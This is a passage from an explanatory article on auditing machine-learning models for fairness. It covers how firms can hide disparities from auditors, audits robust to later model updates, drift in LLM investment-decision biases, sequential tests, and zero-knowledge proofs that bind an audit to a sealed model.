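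The formula treats every model within the tolerated distance as equally likely, and the experiments were less encouraging. In some, models predicted labels such as whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, and the groups compared were men and women. In others, models used 2018 census data from Minnesota to predict labels such as whether a person had a job, and the groups were white people and everyone else. Simulated firms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all of the disparity in most of the original models.

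The researchers next set the tolerated error at that of the best model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiling, the gap that a firm could hide shrank to zero. For another feature of the photographs and for both employment models, a firm could still hide some of the gap however many cases the auditor used. The auditor can demand high accuracy for smiling because it is easy to recognise, but has to tolerate more errors for employment because nobody can predict it very accurately from census answers. Using more cases lets the auditor measure the error rate more precisely, but doesn't lower the rate that an honest firm's model would have.

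The auditor must also keep the cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a firm that knows the auditor's standard of comparison can always find replies that pass both checks, so the auditor can't use a public dataset. The method also suits loans better than prices, because a borrower either repays or defaults, whereas one driver's claims don't reveal the right premium.

### Disparity that the replies leave open

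A firm can answer an audit honestly and then change its model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a firm that does this but keeps the new model consistent with every reply it gave. Many models may fit those replies, and the range of their disparities measures how uncertain the disparity remains after the audit. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate is within a chosen error ε of the disparity of every model that fits the replies.

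Suppose a lender sorts applicants into four income bands and approves everyone at or above a cut-off band. Group A has 10, 30, 20 and 40 per cent of its applicants in bands 1 to 4, and group B has 40, 20, 30 and 10 per cent. The auditor knows these shares but not the cut-off.

| Lowest band approved | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
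| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The auditor asks about band 1, and the lender refuses. The gap could still be anything from 0 to 30 points. The auditor then asks about band 4, and the lender approves. Three cut-offs remain, with gaps of 20 or 30 points, so an estimate of 25 is within 5 points of the truth whichever of them the lender uses now or adopts later. Two queries were enough for this estimate, although finding the exact cut-off could have taken three.

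This works only because the auditor knows that the lender uses a single cut-off. If the lender could approve any combination of bands, it could later approve band 2 and refuse band 3, creating a 40-point gap without contradicting either reply.

Choosing the queries at random can leave the lender much more room to change the gap after the audit. Suppose group A consists of 800 types of applicant, the lender can treat each type separately, and it refuses everyone in group B. Querying 400 types at random gives a good estimate of the current gap. But the lender could then change its decisions on the other 400 and move the gap by as much as 50 percentage points.

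Yan and Zhang's best strategy treats the audit as a game against the least helpful possible replies. If V is the set of models that still fit, the number of queries needed is

Cost(V) = 0 if the disparities in V span at most 2ε,

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after reply y to query x) otherwise.

Computing this is impractical for realistic models, so they also give a randomised method that needs only slightly more queries. The number of queries depends on the type of model. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the current disparity to within ε, or 10,000 for an error of one percentage point. If the model is a weighted sum of d features and the data are well behaved, an auditor can learn almost the whole model with about d·ln(1/ε) queries, or 46 for ten features and the same ε. Both figures leave out constants that could be large.

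Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that queries chosen this way constrain the model so tightly that the firm can hardly improve it. They propose that the firm declare what kind of model it plans to use next, and that the auditor identify which models of that kind would leave the disparity unchanged. In their experiments on data about reoffending and students' grades, a firm replaced a simple model with a neural network or a set of decision trees. At most 12.5 per cent of the candidate replacements kept the original disparity, and in one of the four cases none did.

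With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimates of disparity were off by 0.023 on the reoffending data and 0.008 on the student data. The errors are below 0.005 in the paper's text but not in its table of results. A guarantee requires far more data, on the order of (18/ε²)·ln(8N/α) cases for N candidate models, an error of ε and a failure probability of α. That is about 86,000 cases for 1,000 candidates, an error of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. The method also assumes that the firm declares its plans truthfully and that its customers stay the same. Keeping the disparity constant does not correct one that was already too large.

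### When the supplier changes the model

A firm that rents a model may not know that the model has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked large language models to decide whether to invest in invented start-ups, and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study covered 248,400 calls to models from five providers over 13 months.

Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name. Given identical prompts, it now favoured founders from elite universities by 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.47, and its 0.30 advantage for French names over white American ones had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), though no single effect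 was significant under the strictest test. The 2025 calls did not record which model had answered, so Facchini can't tell what the provider changed.

Replacement models still favored founders from elite universities, but in a different way. DeepSeek's earlier model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who tested only the amounts would have concluded that the preference had mostly disappeared.

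New York City's law on hiring tools lets an employer rely on a bias audit for up to a year, but providers gave anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording the model's version with every response. The favour towards elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the main comparison, so an old audit may still reliably indicate who benefits, but it is a poor guide to whether the disparity is within a tolerance margin.

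### Testing an update against the original

To find out whether an update widened a disparity, an auditor can compare the original and updated models on the same applicants, because the applicants may have changed since last year. Suppose the original model had a gap of 4 points last year, and the updated model has a gap of 6 points now. If the original would have a gap of 8 points among this year's applicants, the update has reduced the disparity by 2 points.

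Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and run both versions on the same new cases. In each period they calculate

|gap of the updated model| − |gap of the original model|,

then average the results. A negative average means that updating reduced the disparity.

Sampling errors can distort this comparison. If a model has no gap, the measured gap will be slightly above or below zero, and taking its absolute value makes either error look like a disparity. In one example, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the original's measured gap averages 2 points, so the measured increase averages about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the measured increase more stable but still leaves it about 2 points too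 low.

The choice of statistical method can also change an audit's conclusion. The researchers simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods of 1,250 cases, and ignored changes of less than half a percentage point. They computed 95 per cent confidence intervals from the same data in two common ways.

| Type of interval | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
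| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The two types of interval were equally wide. The basic interval settled the question more often, but about one in ten of its verdicts was wrong, including 13 that found a reduction where none had happened. Even 12,500 labelled cases were usually too few to settle the question. The results assume that the cases are independent, that the firm has never used them for training or for deciding on an update, and that the auditor doesn't stop early after seeing a favourable figure.

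A smaller gap between groups may not benefit anyone. In a comparison using US census data, the average gap in false alarms between Black and white people fell by 0.69 points after the update when every record counted equally, but rose by 0.53 points when the researchers weighted the records to represent the population. Under both weightings, Black people received more false alarms from the updated model than from the old one.

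Narla proposes an alarm to detect drift between audits. Whenever the measured disparity is above 0.11, the alarm adds the excess to a running total, and it alerts the firm when the total passes 0.1. A steady disparity of 0.13 would trigger it at the sixth measurement, and one of 0.31 at the first. Narla tested it only on simulated drift. The alarm also requires data on each customer's group and a reliable measurement every time, since chance errors can add to the total.

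### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Frequent audits are more practical if each needs fewer queries. After every reply, the sequential test by Pitsiorlas and colleagues compares two hypotheses, that the disparity is above the tolerance margin and that it is not. It finds the version of each hypothesis that best fits the replies and compares their likelihoods. The test reports a violation once the first likelihood is 16 times the second, and compliance once the second is 4.75 times the first.

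Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and, after 200 queries from each group, the lender has approved 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B. Among the pairs of approval rates with a permitted gap, 55 and 50 per cent fit these results best. The results are about 7.5 times as likely under the observed rates as under that pair, which is not enough to report a violation, so the audit continues. If the observed rates stay the same, the audit reports a violation after about 275 queries per group.

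The researchers tested this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They allowed at most 4,000 queries and ran each audit 20 times. The table gives the results for one type of model. A fixed-size audit used all 4,000 queries, except in the last row, where only 3,362 people were available.

| Data | Criterion | True gap | Average queries | Correct, sequential | Correct, fixed size |
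|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey | Demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| California survey | Equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 95% |
| Older census data | Demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| Older census data | Equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

None of the sequential audits in the table reached a wrong verdict, and all the failures were inconclusive. The saving was very large when the gap was far above the margin and modest when it was close. The comparison in the last row is unfair to the sequential test, because the fixed-size audit queried everyone in the group the researchers had used to calculate the true gap, so it could not be wrong.

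An auditor who saw the model's raw scores needed 708 queries instead of 2,349 to find the breach of demographic parity on the California survey, although the test then checks a gap in scores, not decisions. The researchers don't claim exact error rates for their stopping rules. The test assumes that the model doesn't change during the audit and that the firm's replies are genuine, so it would reach a wrong verdict sooner if the firm altered them.

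### Sealing the model

Cryptography can tie an audit to a particular model without revealing the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or refuse claims.

The insurer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights and a random number. Nobody can recover the model from the code, and the insurer can't later find a different model that matches it.

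The insurer next runs the sealed model on the auditor's test cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof of the result. To produce the proof, a program turns the model's calculations into equations. The proof convinces the auditor that the insurer knows weights that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment, without revealing the weights. The insurer can use such a proof to show that the model's disparity on the test cases is below the tolerance margin.

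After the audit, the insurer can attach to each decision a proof that the sealed model produced it from the customer's details. If the insurer switched to another model, it could not produce a valid proof. Without these proofs, a customer knows that some model passed an audit, but not whether that model made the decision.

### Proof times and what they buy

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first system to prove a fairness score for a network with tens of millions of parameters, and the system ran on a laptop.

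| Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 808,000 | 3.5 s | 412 MB | 0.5 s |
| 25 million | 51 s | 648 MB | 3.0 s |
| 47 million | 343 s | 1,175 MB | 15.8 s |

An earlier system would have needed an estimated 115 days for a network of 42.5 million parameters. FairZK is faster because it doesn't run the model on any test cases. It calculates an upper limit on the disparity from the weights and some summary figures about the two groups. For a logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of features, the limit is

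0.25·|Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ| + 0.5·Σᵢ |wᵢ|mᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i, dᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages, and mᵢ is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. With one feature, a weight of 2, a difference of 0.1 and a furthest distance of 1, the limit is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. A disparity in approval rates can't exceed 1 anyway, so this proves nothing about how large it is.

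The limits for neural networks are much looser, as were the ceilings that verifiers computed for power-grid networks. On one income dataset, networks with true disparities of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007 had proven limits of 98, 57 and 55. Zhang and colleagues suggest using these limits to compare models with the same structure, but even that comparison is rough. The third network's disparity was about a fourteenth of the second's, yet its limit was only 4 per cent lower.

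The more informative proof is practical for a small model. Proving every prediction that a three-layer network made on the same income data took 40 seconds, and proving a sample of 7,600 predictions took 6 seconds. These proofs establish the actual disparity on the test cases, so an insurer with a small pricing model should use them instead of FairZK's score.

Proving every decision takes more computation as models grow. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that proving a language model's response of 64 tokens, or short pieces of text, took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores. Producing the response took less than a tenth of a second. A firm with a large model might be able to prove only a sample of its decisions, which the auditor would choose after customers have received them.

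A proof can also cover training. For XGBoost, a widely used program that builds models from decision trees, *ZKBoost* (2026) proves that the sealed model came from running the stated training procedure on a sealed dataset. Such a proof could help enforce a rule about how a model is trained, such as a ban on using credit history, though the insurer would also have to prove that the dataset contained none.

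### Gaps between the proof and the customer

A fairness proof may be tied to the audited model less firmly than its description suggests. *ZK-SR117* (2026) lets a bank prove fair-lending statistics to a supervisor, who supplies a random number that determines which records are tested. The design calls for a separate commitment to the model's weights, but the working version doesn't have one. Its proof confirms that some set of weights produced the statistic and that the proof matches the supervisor's checking key, but the supervisor can't independently check those weights against a model the bank discloses.

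Test cases that the firm has already seen are a more common weakness. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable, three of them because they were designed for tests on public data. In one demonstration, a model certified as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit's cases was less than 30 per cent accurate on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it certified accuracy only on the audit's cases. The remedy is for the firm to seal its model before the auditor tests it, and for the auditor to use new cases in each audit that are independent of the model and its training data.

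A proof also cannot show that the data were accurate and complete. A bank that leaves its worst-treated applicants out of the records it supplies can still produce a valid proof that the disparity among the rest is small. Similarly, Guidehouse could correctly recalculate Meta's figures without confirming the counts behind them.

The proof would also be valid if the rule were wrong, as in the earlier test that left tax out of the £1,200 cap. It covers only the sealed model, not fees that another program adds afterwards. An insurer could prove a premium of £1,190 and still bill the driver £1,230, so the audit layer has to compare the proven price with the final bill.
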